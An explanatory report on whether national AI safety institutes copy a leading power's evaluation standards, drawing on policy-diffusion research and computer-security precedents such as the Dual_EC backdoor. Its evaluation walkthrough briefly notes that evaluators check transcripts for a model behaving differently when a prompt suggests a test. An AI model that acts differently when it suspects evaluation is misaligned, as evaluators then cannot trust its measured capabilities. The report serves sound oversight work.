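# Do national AI safety institutes adopt a leading power's evaluation standards?

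## The institutes, their network, and what an evaluation standard consists of

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and develops methods for testing them. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, during a summit on AI safety in the UK. TIME reported that both governments wanted the technical capacity to judge cutting-edge models themselves. Other governments followed. Ten governments, counting the European Union as one, now belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES, or the Network).

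An evaluation standard is any shared rule about testing AI systems. The network's smaller and allied members could adopt the standards of a leading power, chiefly the United States, or develop their own. This matters because agreement on a method is some evidence that it is sound if the institutes reached it independently, but if they copied it from one institute, they also copied any errors in it.

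The British and American institutes have changed names. The British one became the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025. The American one, part of the standards agency NIST, began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) later that year. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. By October the American institute had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Most of its published work still carries the name CAISI.

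### One evaluation from start to finish

The Network's guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), sets out the steps for tests that a computer can grade, such as an institute's test of whether a new language model would help someone break into computer systems.

Evaluators first write down why they are testing and exactly what they intend to measure. "Cyber misuse" is too broad to measure, so they need a narrower target, such as "finding known kinds of flaw in a program's code". This wording also makes clear what the test doesn't cover, such as tricking an employee into giving up a password.

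Next the evaluators choose a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing models. Evaluation software such as UK AISI's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot includes many public benchmarks. The evaluators read some of the tasks by hand and check that the difficulty suits the purpose. If the best models all score so high that the benchmark no longer separates them, it is "saturated". The evaluators also check whether the tasks could have leaked into the model's training data, which may inflate its score.

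The next component is the procedure, which covers the prompts, settings, tools and number of attempts. A model that fails with a default prompt may succeed with clearer instructions or more time to reason, so evaluators adjust the procedure until the test shows what the model can do. They call this capability elicitation. But if they tune the prompt too closely to particular questions, the score tells us nothing about how the model would do on others. To guard against this, NAAIMES recommends splitting the benchmark three ways: a handful of items for first experiments, 70 to 80 per cent for tuning, and 20 to 30 per cent that nobody looks at until the final run. With 200 questions, that might mean 4, 146 and 50. The percentages are a rule of thumb, and the tuning share can be smaller for a very large benchmark. Evaluators must also decide whether to leave the developer's safeguards on, because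 a model that refuses to answer reveals little about what it knows. If the model works as an agent, using tools over many steps, they also have to choose the tools and build an isolated environment. The Network's guidance leaves most of that to other documents.

Evaluators first run a small trial to catch bugs before the full evaluation. They put each question to the model several times because its answers vary even with the randomness setting at zero. A program can mark answers that are either right or wrong. For open-ended answers, a second language model, the judge model, applies a written marking scheme, and people check a sample of its marks. The evaluators then read transcripts to check whether the model looked up answers online or behaved differently because something in the prompt suggested a test.

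The last part of an evaluation standard is the report. If the model answers 30 of the 50 final questions correctly, it scores 60 per cent, with a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50), or about 7 percentage points. A second institute that put 50 different questions of the same kind to the same model could easily get 50 or 70 per cent without either institute having made a mistake. Institutes often publish comparisons instead. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, reports on its website that two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months before them.

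### Five layers

Most of these steps involve a choice that another institute could make differently. The choices fall into five layers, illustrated here with the same cyber example.

| Layer | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risks tested | Which dangers the institute looks for | Help with breaking into computer systems |
| Benchmarks | Which tasks stand for that danger | A public set of flawed programs to search |
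| Procedure | Prompts, tools, attempts, scoring | Ten attempts per task, safeguards off |
| Reporting | What the institute discloses, and to whom | Score, error margin and settings in public; dangerous tasks kept private |
| Thresholds for action | What result counts as too dangerous, and what follows | A developer must delay release if the model completes a whole attack unaided |

Institutes that agree on one layer of a standard can still differ on the next. Two institutes could truthfully say that they use the same benchmark and still report very different scores for the same model. Suppose the model has a 20 per cent chance of solving any task at each attempt. An institute that averages over attempts would report 20 per cent, while one that allows ten attempts and counts a task as solved if any of them succeeds would report about 89 per cent (1 − 0.8¹⁰, if the attempts are independent).

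The Network's own texts show that members can agree on principles, and even on procedure, without agreeing on a complete evaluation standard. At the founding, the members agreed that risk assessments should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder, iterative and reproducible, according to NIST's fact sheet *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International...*. A government could accept all six criteria and still choose its own risks, benchmarks and thresholds. The 2026 guidance covers procedure in much more detail but excludes the interpretation of results. Two members that follow it exactly can therefore look at the same score and disagree about whether the model is safe to release.

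### How the Network works

The Network grew out of a statement of intent that governments signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Germany and Italy had signed it and were potential members, but CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) recounts that in September the American secretaries of state and commerce announced Kenya as the last founding member instead. The other nine are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. The ten bodies differ in kind. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission statement* (2024) covers "government mandated offices" as well as institutes, and *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) contrasts Kenya with the other members, which it says all had a dedicated institute.

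The United States chaired the members' first meeting, in San Francisco in November 2024. The members described the Network as "a forum", and it has no power to bind them. The American fact sheet left governance, structure and the frequency of meetings for the members to discuss. The public record since then shows informal practice more than formal rules. Members meet alongside a large conference, discuss drafts, and publish what all of them can accept. They met in San Diego in December 2025 and in Seoul in July 2026, where they marked the completion of their first best-practice guidance. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) described an earlier list of points as "preliminary consensus". The published texts do not record who wrote the first drafts or what members struck out, which makes it harder to tell a common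 view from one member's view published under ten names.

The Network also took its present name at the San Diego meeting, and the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced Britain's new role as Network Coordinator. This role is the closest the Network has to the central secretariat that *Safer together*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, recommended for aligning research and standardising evaluations. It does not put Britain in charge. CAISI hosted the meeting, and NIST has stated that CAISI will keep advocating for American interests in the Network's discussions.

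Members also publish under their own names. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that three institutes published papers alongside the July 2026 guidance. Singapore's paper is on testing whole products instead of models alone, Canada's is on what evaluators should disclose, and France's is on what to test first when money is short. The next shared texts will cover agents.

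*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper from April, calls the Network's coordinating role "increasingly nominal" because the United States has withdrawn from joint testing. That looks too strong after the July guidance, though agreeing on a text requires less of a government than testing a model together. Some of the diplomacy has moved outside the Network. On 9 November 2026, governments and seven companies backed independent evaluations in a joint appeal from Paris, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The British prime minister offered UK AISI's expertise. Japan's prime minister supported closer exchange on risk assessment but added that states could take different approaches to overseeing models.

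### What role in standards the institutes could have

Before the Network had met, Fort's *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) compared three settings in which institutes might help write international standards. Fort judged each setting by how fast it could respond, how legitimate others would find it, and how much expertise it could draw on.

The first setting is a group of the like-minded governments that signed the Seoul Declaration. It rates high on speed and expertise but low on legitimacy, since nearly all of its members are rich. Fort thought it best suited to standards that depend on shared values and a similar tolerance for risk, such as safety thresholds. The second setting adds China, which makes it slower and somewhat more legitimate. It suits rules that build trust, such as plans for responding to incidents. The third is the existing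 AI committee of the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, which has 39 participating members. It has broad legitimacy but typically revises a standard only every five years. Each country has one seat, usually held by its national standards body, so institutes could do little more than advise. Fort meant the three to run side by side.

Fort expected the first setting to produce an "AISI effect", modelled on the "Brussels effect" by which EU rules spread beyond the EU. Countries outside the group would adopt the institutes' standards because of the institutes' reputation, and would be more likely to do so if those standards became binding in the institutes' own countries. Fort gives no example of this happening. The paper gives reasons to expect either the American or the British institute to lead the group. The American institute had an official role in setting standards, which most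 of the others lacked. But Fort called UK AISI "an international leader in AI safety" and thought it could help steer the group if its government widened its mandate.

The Network's membership is much like Fort's first setting, with Kenya in place of Germany and Italy. Its output has followed the forecast less closely. Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, also wanted members to seek consensus on safety frameworks, the documents in which AI companies set out what they will do when a model becomes dangerous. These frameworks belong to the layer of thresholds, which the Network's first guidance does not address.

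### Money, staff, law and access

The American institute has a budget of 15 million dollars a year and the British one nearly 90 million, according to a recent article in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*. A recent Greek report, Reporter.gr's *«Μπλόκο» σε OpenAI και Anthropic πριν δώσουν νέα μοντέλα AI στη Βρετανία*, puts the British budget at about 66 million pounds, which is consistent with Delo's figure. UK AISI also advertises more than 100 technical staff.

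The six-to-one ratio overstates the British advantage, because the American institute can draw on experts from other agencies. Since 2024 it has led a taskforce on national security risks with experts from the departments of defence, energy and homeland security and from the National Security Agency. The recorded sums for the smaller members are modest and tied to single projects. When the network was founded, South Korea pledged 1.8 million dollars a year for research on AI-generated content through its institute's programme, and Australia about 1.4 million through its national science agency.

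Neither of the two big institutes has a firm legal basis. A ministerial decision rather than a statute created UK AISI, and developers voluntarily let it test models before release, as Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* notes. No US federal law requires developers to report dangerous capabilities to the government. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, binds companies that sell there.

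Access to unreleased models is the resource an institute can lose fastest. In a letter quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, UK AISI's director told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic gave no organisation outside the United States its Mythos 5.1 model before the launch on 1 September 2026. The institute did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. Later in September, the White House asked both companies to withhold new models from the British until American officials had reviewed them. On 12 October the British AI minister announced that access was secure again. Asked how long that would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

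### Three candidates for leader

"Leading power" could thus mean three different governments, each strongest in a different layer. The strength of the United States is its developers, which produced 59 notable models in 2025, compared with one from Britain, according to the Stanford figures that Delo cites. The US government can decide who tests a model first, and it has an agency, NIST, that specializes in writing standards. Its direct influence should be most visible in procedural guidance and in which models an ally gets to examine.

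Britain has the best-funded institute and coordinates the network. It also offers its testing software, Inspect, for free. An institute that runs its tests in Inspect adopts British ways of querying models and logging results, perhaps without deciding to.

The European Union bases its claim on law, which affects reporting and thresholds. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires evidence that evaluations are valid and reproducible, as NAAIMES points out to evaluators everywhere. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Reuters in October 2026 that the AI Act is enough to deal with rogue AI systems, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). The White House accord that six American companies signed a month earlier is voluntary and has no formal means of enforcement.

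## Why standards become alike, and how to tell copying from independent agreement

An allied institute can end up with the same test as the American, British or European one without having taken it from any of them. Political scientists have met the same problem with tax rates, pensions and smoking bans, and they distinguish convergence from diffusion. Convergence means that policies become more alike over time, whatever the cause. Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006), in their *Introduction* to a symposium on the spread of free markets and democracy, use "diffusion" for cases where one government's decisions are "systematically conditioned by prior policy choices made in other countries".

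Governments can adopt similar policies without influencing each other, because similar problems may call for similar solutions, as Gilardi (2012) points out in *Methods for the analysis of policy interdependence*. Influence can also make policies diverge. Starke (2013) notes in *Qualitative methods for the study of policy diffusion* that a government may study a neighbour's policy, judge it a failure and do the opposite. Similarly, an institute might write harder cyber tests because it found the American ones too easy.

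### Four ways a standard travels

Simmons and colleagues distinguish four routes, which they call coercion, competition, learning and emulation.

Coercion, or pressure, covers more than threats. A powerful state can attach conditions to loans or trade, or control expertise that a weaker state needs. It can also use what the political scientist Lloyd Gruber called "go-it-alone power", which requires no threat. The large state acts for its own reasons, and the others lose out if they stay as they are. Gruber's example is Mexico, which opened its economy after the United States and Canada formed a free trade area. The mildest form of coercion is the focal point. When several standards would work about equally well and everyone gains from sharing one, the largest state's choice is the obvious one to adopt. Daniel Drezner built a general theory on this kind of power in *All Politics Is Global*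 (2007). He argued that the governments with the biggest markets settle international rules among themselves, and that rival standards appear when they disagree.

To prove that states adopted a policy under pressure, Simmons and colleagues ask for evidence showing who applied the pressure, that they favoured the policy, and what channel they used. The states that adopt the policy should also be those that depend most on the powerful state. For AI institutes, the most likely channels are access to unreleased models and access to advanced chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposed using chips this way, by requiring a state to have a certified system of AI regulation before it could import the best ones.

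Competition works between equals, when a government changes its rules because a rival for the same investors or export markets has changed its own. For this to happen, the policy must affect business fairly soon and governments must know who their rivals are. Gilardi describes a related effect that works through companies, the "California effect", named after that state's car emission rules. Strict rules in an important market change how foreign exporters behave and sometimes what their home governments require. Anu Bradford's "Brussels effect" is the European version. In her account, companies often apply EU rules everywhere because one product line costs less than several, and some then press their own governments to adopt the same rules so that domestic rivals bear the same costs.

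These arguments fit some layers of an evaluation standard better than others. A threshold that delays a product's release could matter to a company deciding where to launch, but a company seems unlikely to move its business because an institute allows ten attempts per task instead of five.

Learning means using other governments' choices as evidence about what works. Simmons and colleagues describe it in Bayesian terms. A government starts with a rough estimate of how likely each of several theories is, then updates it with each new result, usually becoming more certain. It may still reach the wrong conclusion, for example through what economists call herd behaviour. Suppose that two institutes try out a benchmark, like the results and adopt it. A third gets mildly bad results but reasons that the other two probably know better, so it adopts the benchmark and keeps its doubts to itself. A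 fourth sees three adoptions and gives up its own doubts even more readily, although only the first two adoptions carry any information.

Emulation, or imitation, happens when a government adopts a policy because respected peers or experts consider it proper. The government may be unable to judge whether the policy works, or even to carry it out. Simmons and colleagues cite research by Strang and Chang on treaties that guarantee welfare rights. Many countries ratified these treaties, but welfare spending rose afterwards only in developed countries. An institute could likewise publish an evaluation procedure modelled on a better-known one but lack the staff to run it.

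Garrett, Dobbin and Simmons, in *Conclusion*, review a volume of statistical studies on subjects from corporate tax to women's rights. They find strong evidence that policies spread through competition and emulation, and much less that they spread through coercion or learning. After the United States cut its corporate tax rate and closed loopholes in 1986, other rich countries made similar changes because they feared losing investment, despite evidence that the approach would not work for them. Privatisation spread further in countries with more American-trained economists, and the researchers checked that this was not simply because governments already keen to privatise had hired them. The clearest case of coercion was the European Union, which required countries to open their capital markets as a condition of membership.

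Tax and privatisation differ from AI testing, so those results are only a rough guide. Still, the Network cannot impose conditions of that kind, and most testing procedures have little direct effect on investment, so imitation remains a serious possibility. This is true even among technical specialists, who might prefer to call what they do learning. The studies are also a reason to doubt that description. Lee and Strang found that governments cut their public workforces after seeing evidence that cuts had helped other economies, but ignored evidence that larger public sectors had helped. Economists had already persuaded these governments to expect cuts to help.

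The routes also overlap. When the International Monetary Fund recommends a policy, a borrower may follow because it needs the loan, because the Fund's economists have prestige, or both. Similarly, an institute that wants early access to American models and admires American methods could adopt American standards for either reason or both.

### Two explanations without copying

Two institutes' standards can also match without either copying the other, because both drew on a common source, such as a university's benchmark or a company's risk policy. A common source may still carry national influence. If it is a Californian company's safety policy, American ideas have reached both institutes without any action by the American government. International standards bodies can also be a common source, and Fort notes that industry usually leads their decisions.

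Institutes may also arrive at the same standards independently because the problem has few sensible solutions. Any competent evaluator will put each question to a model several times, without needing to copy the United States. A single event can also prompt every institute to make similar changes at once. If a company releases a model that is much better at hacking, ten institutes may start new cyber tests within a month. Starke calls such an event a "common shock" and insists that researchers rule it out, along with independent domestic causes, before they ask how a policy spread between countries.

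Each explanation leads to different expectations about the institutes:

| Explanation | What the record should show | If the leader changes course |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure | The institutes most dependent on American models or chips adopt first, often after an offer or a threat | Followers move too, for as long as they depend on the leader |
| Competition | Institutes match those of countries courting the same companies | Followers move if staying put would cost them business |
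| Learning | Adoption follows results showing that a test works, and institutes drop tests that fail | Followers move only if the evidence has changed |
| Imitation | Institutes copy the most admired institute, including parts they cannot use | Followers move if they still admire the leader |
| Common source | The match covers what the third party supplied and ends there | Others stay put unless the source changes |
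| Same problem, same answer | Institutes agree where few answers would work and differ on arbitrary details | Others stay put |

### Galton's problem

Anthropologists faced the problem of separating these explanations before political scientists did. In *On a Method of Investigating the Development of Institutions* (1889), the anthropologist Edward Tylor used records of marriage customs among about 350 peoples to compare how often pairs of customs occurred together with how often they would have done so by chance. Naming a parent after a child occurred with the husband living among his wife's family in 22 cases, where chance might have produced 11. It occurred with the husband ceremonially avoiding his wife's relatives in 14 cases, where chance might have produced 4. Tylor wanted to infer from such patterns that the same causes operated in all human societies.

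According to Gilardi, the statistician Francis Galton objected in the discussion that the customs of different societies could all have come from a single model. If so, the comparison would contain only one independent observation, however many societies it listed. Researchers still call this Galton's problem, and it arises whenever the cases in a comparison may have influenced one another.

Whether institutes copied each other or agreed independently affects how much weight the Network should give their agreement. Suppose an institute that reviews an unsound test has a 30 per cent chance of missing the flaw. If three institutes review it independently, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.3³, or just under 3 per cent. If one reviews it and the other two copy the verdict, the chance is still 30 per cent. In both cases an outsider sees three institutes using the same test.

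### What an overlap in benchmarks can show

Tylor's method of counting coincidences carries over to benchmarks, and so does its weakness. The numbers in this example are invented.

There are 60 public benchmarks. Institute A uses 12 of them, institute B uses 10, and they share 7. If B had chosen at random, each of its benchmarks would have had a 12 in 60 chance of being one of A's, so the expected overlap is 10 × 12/60 = 2. About 14.3 million of the roughly 75.4 billion ways to choose 10 benchmarks from 60 include 7 or more of A's 12, so the probability of an overlap that large by chance is about 1 in 5,300.

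The overlap of 7 benchmarks would not be evidence of copying if both institutes considered only the 15 best-known benchmarks because those have good documentation and run in the usual software. A uses 12 of the 15, so at most 3 of B's 10 can be ones that A left out, and at least 7 must coincide. The observed overlap is therefore the smallest possible, and random choice would produce an average overlap of 8.

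Between those extremes, the result depends heavily on how many benchmarks the institutes seriously considered:

| Benchmarks considered by both | Expected overlap | Chance of 7 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2 | 0.0002 |
| 30 | 4 | 0.02 |
| 20 | 6 | 0.32 |
| 15 | 8 | 1 |

Outsiders usually know which benchmarks institutes A and B used but not which ones they considered and rejected, so they can't reliably calculate the probability that the two would choose the same ones by chance. Institutes also don't choose benchmarks at random, so a low probability doesn't show that one copied the other. B may have copied A, A may have copied B, both may have followed a university's ranking, or both may have independently judged the same benchmarks to be good. Overlaps in datasets and code, such as those in the Network's joint tests, need the same caution.

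### Evidence that separates copying from agreement

Better evidence comes from details that copying would leave behind and independent work would not.

Dates and citations are the most direct evidence of copying. If a draft or a change to published code shows that one institute had another's text before writing its own, copying becomes much more plausible. In an example Starke takes from Kurt Weyland's research on pensions in Latin America, the budget director at Bolivia's finance ministry heard the architect of Chile's pension privatisation speak at a conference, talked to him over lunch, and later described the meeting as a turning point. Chilean experts then advised Bolivia for years. Weyland's chronology also weakened the rival explanation that the World Bank and the IMF drove the reforms, since in most of his cases they backed the wave of reform only after it had begun. Brazil and Costa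 Rica studied the Chilean reform too but chose something less radical, so contact does not always lead to adoption.

Documents can understate or overstate foreign influence. Starke notes that policymakers often hide it to keep the credit for themselves. An institute may also cite an ally's guidance out of courtesy, after it has made up its mind. Dates can mislead too, because a follower that expects a change can move first. Britain renamed its institute before the United States did, but only a few weeks after the American presidency changed hands, so Britain may have led or may have been anticipating the American change. Even a complete record may not show why one country copied another. Lee and Strang, whom Starke quotes, make this point about an Australian reform modelled on a British one. Australia might have looked to Britain because of colonial history, trade, rivalry or several other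 ties, and more detail about the British programme would not settle which.

Shared mistakes are often stronger evidence of copying than shared good practice. Scholars of old manuscripts use them to work out which copies descend from which. Two copies that agree on a correct sentence may both preserve what the author wrote. But if they share a mistake that two scribes would be unlikely to make separately, one copy probably descends from the other, or both from a lost third. Mistakes that appear in only one copy help show the direction of copying. If copy B garbles a passage that copy A has right, and no scribe could have guessed the original words, then A was not copied from B. Similarly, J. C. Sharman found governments copying foreign legislation with the drafting errors still in it, which Starke calls an excellent example of a "smoking gun".

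In AI testing, the equivalent might be a wrong answer in a marking key, a misspelt prompt or an odd numerical setting. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that institutes A and B both stop a model after exactly 37 uses of a tool. One independent evaluator in 200 would pick 37, while an institute that copied A's set-up would keep the number half the time. The match is 100 times more likely under copying than under independent choice (0.5 / 0.005), so someone who had put the chance of copying at 10 per cent should now put it at about 92 per cent. If instead both institutes allow ten attempts per task, and one independent evaluator in four would choose ten, the match is only twice as likely under copying, and the estimate should rise from 10 per cent to about 18 per cent.

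This test is weak when both institutes drew on a common source. If 37 is the default in a popular piece of software, the match shows only that both institutes used that software. Two institutes that use the same public benchmark will likewise share every error in its answer key. Round numbers are also poor evidence of copying, because officials can easily choose the same one independently. Belfield wrote in 2024 that a training run of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations had "emerged as a standard" for extra government scrutiny. Officials who wanted a simple rule that would catch only the very largest models had few powers of ten to choose from. Even so, they did not all choose the same one, and the EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵.

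An institute's standard is independent if the institute would have kept it even had the leading institute chosen differently. Normally nobody can observe this, but a change in the leader's policy for domestic reasons comes closest to an experiment. When a new president drops a topic from the American institute's work, for example, the scientific case for testing it has not changed. If allied institutes soon drop the topic too, they were probably following the American institute, but if they continue testing it, the standard has some support of its own.

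An institute that has trained its staff on a borrowed test may, however, keep using it out of habit after the leading power has stopped. Simmons and colleagues observe that governments are reluctant to change course when adjustment is expensive and the benefit uncertain. Continued use therefore shows that the institute doesn't depend on the leading power now, but it is little evidence of where the test came from. An institute that makes the same change as the leading power may not be copying it either. Voters in both countries may have elected governments with similar views, or both institutes may have concluded from the same new model that an old test was useless.

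If an institute in a country with no security ties to Washington and no early access to American models adopts the same rule, pressure between allies is unlikely to be the reason. The international standards committee that Fort discusses is one place to look for such agreement, because its members include Brazil, Egypt and India as well as American allies. Belfield reports that a draft Chinese law also tied scrutiny to the amount of computing used in training, which suggests that this approach had some appeal beyond America's allies.

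Agreement across political divides can still come from imitation. Simmons and colleagues describe how every country expanded mass schooling between 1950 and 1970, whatever its ideology or level of development. John Meyer and his co-authors, who documented this, attributed it to a worldwide norm about what a modern state should do, rather than to each state discovering separately that schools were useful. Engineers in rival countries also read the same papers, so a Chinese institute that agrees with an American one may have learned from it without any pressure.

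The remaining test is whether an institute recorded its reasons and checked the standard for itself. A convincing record would include the alternatives, the reasons for rejecting them, the findings of trials with local languages or local experts, and what result would have led to a different choice. An institute that compared three benchmarks and chose the American one based on the results has much better grounds for calling its choice independent than one that ran only the American benchmark and found that it worked.

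However, an institute can easily write its reasons after it has decided, and a trial can be too weak to change anyone's mind. The governments Lee and Strang studied also had evidence for their decisions, but they counted only the part that agreed with them. A useful check is whether the institute has ever rejected or changed something from the same source.

None of these tests is decisive alone, partly because they measure different things. Shared errors help show where a text came from, while an institute's reaction to a change in the leader's policy helps show whether it still depends on the leader. Starke recommends combining detailed histories of single cases with comparisons across countries and careful thought about what would have happened otherwise. For the institutes, that would mean, for example, tracing one prompt through its drafts, checking whether institutes with less American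 access also use it, and asking whether the institutes would have written something similar anyway.

### Origin and quality

A standard's origin does not show whether it is good. A small institute with a few evaluators may do better with a well-tested American procedure than with one it invents in a hurry. Its own procedure would be independent, but it might use too few questions or leak the answers into the prompt. In cryptography, for example, outsiders can examine a method thoroughly no matter who wrote it.

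Copying a standard becomes dangerous when nobody checks whether it works. Garrett and colleagues warn of policies spreading by "unreasoned" mimicry "without a real performance check". An institute can borrow a standard and still check it. Suppose it adopts an American cyber benchmark, works through 50 of the tasks by hand, and finds that the answer key is wrong for 4 of them. Once it corrects those answers, its standard is still derived from the American one, but better. If it reports the errors to the Americans, they can improve their version too.

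## How allies treated American standards in computer security

NIST was publishing computer security standards long before it housed an AI institute, and many of the governments now in the Network had to decide whether to use them. Sometimes they accepted an American draft almost without question, and once they voted one down. The records of these decisions are also richer than the AI institutes' own, because they include ballots, internal emails and leaked memos.

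### Dual_EC_DRBG

Encryption needs random numbers, because anyone who can predict a secret key can read whatever it protects. Computers get most of these numbers from a generator, a formula that turns a little real randomness into a long stream of numbers. The US National Security Agency (NSA) designed one such generator, Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual_EC).

Dual EC DRBG uses two fixed points on an elliptic curve, P and Q, and a secret number s. At each step it multiplies s by Q and releases most of the result, then multiplies s by P to get the next secret number. John Kelsey, who co-wrote NIST's version, explained in *800-90 and Dual EC DRBG* that whoever chose the points may know a number a for which P = a × Q. That person could guess the few bits withheld from an output and multiply the completed output by a to get the next secret number, and with it all later output.

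Clock arithmetic gives a simplified example. If numbers wrap round at 101, Q is 7 and P is 35, then a is 5. When s is 12, the output is 12 × 7 = 84, and the next secret number is 12 × 35 = 420, which wraps round to 16. An eavesdropper who sees 84 and knows a can calculate 5 × 84 = 420 and also get 16. Anyone could work out a from numbers this small, but nobody can in practice on a well-chosen curve, so only the person who picked the points can use the back door.

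By 2003, a committee of the international standards bodies ISO and IEC had its own draft standard on random numbers, without Dual_EC, and 19 of the 24 countries that voted had approved it. According to *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015), only the United States objected to the whole document, and it submitted a 153-page replacement that included Dual_EC. Two years later, ISO published a standard that included Dual_EC.

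*NSA says it 'finessed' Canada, seizing control of global crypto* (Maclean's, 2013) quotes an NSA memo describing "behind-the-scenes finessing" with the head of the Canadian delegation and with CSE, Canada's signals intelligence agency. According to the memo, the NSA then became "the sole editor" of the draft. CSE replied that it had taken part as an equal with the NSA and other members, but it did not directly deny the memo's account. If the memo is accurate, Canada gained influence over the draft by being close to the Americans and then gave that influence up.

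Project Bullrun's *Where does Dual EC come from?* (2014) shows that ISO published the Dual EC generator in 2005, before NIST did in June 2006. Some press reports had reversed the order. Both standards contain the same points, P and Q, which came from the NSA and which two committees would never have chosen independently. The allies had therefore accepted an American draft before NIST had finished reviewing it.

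NIST's review was weak too. In October 2004 Kelsey asked where Q came from. Don Johnson, who had presented the generator at a NIST workshop, replied that the NSA had vetoed a more transparent way of producing it and that he was not allowed to discuss the idea publicly. The American drafting committee later discussed the possible back door, but Kelsey recalls that it "didn't seem like a real threat", and at least one company had already built the original points into a product. The committee kept those points and let users generate their own, but nobody seems to have done so.

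Outside researchers found other faults. In March 2006 Kristian Gjøsteen, in Norway, sent NIST a paper showing that the generator's output was measurably biased. Two researchers in Eindhoven improved his attack in May and called the generator insecure. NIST still published the generator in June. When two Microsoft researchers publicly described the possible back door in 2007, NIST answered that it had no evidence that anyone held the secret numbers.

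Kelsey (2015) later acknowledged in *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review* that NIST had relied on the NSA for expertise it lacked and had ignored or minimised outside feedback. NIST had thus trusted a better-staffed agency on a subject it could not judge for itself, as a small ally might trust NIST on a standard.

Dual_EC also spread through products. In Scientific American's *NSA Efforts to Evade Encryption Technology Damaged U.S. Cryptography Standard*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier said that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco included it mainly to qualify for government contracts. Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make it the default in a widely used software library. Foreign users of that library could end up with Dual_EC without any decision by their governments.

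In September 2013, newspapers citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden reported that the NSA had deliberately weakened encryption standards. NIST immediately issued a bulletin telling users to stop using Dual_EC. In April 2014 it removed the algorithm from its draft guidance, citing its own evaluation and a lack of public confidence (NIST, 2014). The ISO committee published its warning, *A Cautionary Note on the Use of ISO/IEC 18031:2011* (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27, 2013), in December 2013 and cited NIST's bulletin. ISO may have been following NIST this time, but both were also reacting to the same leak.

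The affair damaged NIST less than one might expect. In *Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG*, Kostyuk and Landau (2022) find that it strengthened the desire of some governments and companies to develop their own standards, but that NIST soon became a largely trusted source of international standards again, including new encryption meant to withstand quantum computers.

### Simon and Speck

In 2013, the NSA published Simon and Speck under its own name as ciphers for small, cheap devices. The United States proposed them to the same ISO committee a year later. According to *NSA backs down in encryption row*, a Reuters report reprinted by iTnews, experts from Germany, Japan and Israel worried that the NSA was promoting the ciphers because it knew how to break them. A German delegate wrote that all seven of his country's experts were "very concerned", and the Israeli delegate Orr Dunkelman said, "I don't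 trust the designers."

The critics also had technical objections. The designers had published no peer-reviewed account of their work, academics had found some weaknesses, and the need for new ciphers was unclear. But the allies did not all agree. Chris Mitchell, a British delegate, supported the ciphers because nobody had broken them, although he said that trust in American government participants was "now non-existent".

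To pass, a proposal needed support from two-thirds of the countries that voted for or against it. The first ballot went 15 to 8 in favour, one vote short, and 26 countries abstained. At a meeting in New Zealand in 2017, the Americans handed out a 22-page explanation of the design and dropped the lightest versions. The next ballot passed by a single vote, with Germany, Japan and Israel still opposed. A third ballot failed, 14 to 8, while the designers refused requests for more detail. In April 2018 the working group cancelled the project.

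The rejection does not show that the ciphers were unsafe. Schneier (2018), in *Two NSA Algorithms Rejected by the ISO*, doubted that they had back doors. That November, ISO published standards for using both ciphers in radio tags, according to NSA's *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update*. The standards catalogue Genorma lists the Simon standard under a different subcommittee, which handles automatic identification and data capture. The result therefore depended partly on which committee voted.

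### The Common Criteria

The Common Criteria are a shared method for evaluating the security of products such as firewalls and smart cards. They grew out of separate American, Canadian and European schemes in the 1990s, so no single government wrote them. Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA), member states accept one another's certificates, so a company doesn't need a new evaluation in every country. The arrangement had 26 members around the time of its last major revision, according to *Updates from ICCC Include CCRA Revisions*, a page by the consultancy Corsec. Of the four cases, the arrangement is the closest to one AI institute accepting another's test results.

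That revision narrowed what members had to accept. In September 2012 they all backed the idea of collaborative protection profiles. Each of these is a set of security requirements for one type of product, written jointly by companies, laboratories, governments and academics. CCRA's *Vision statement* proposed recognizing other certificates only up to level 2 on a seven-level scale of how thoroughly a laboratory has examined a product. The old arrangement had covered levels up to 4. The CCRA recorded that two states objected to the new limit, but it was adopted. The new arrangement took effect in September 2014, according to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, a page from BSI, Germany's federal cybersecurity office.

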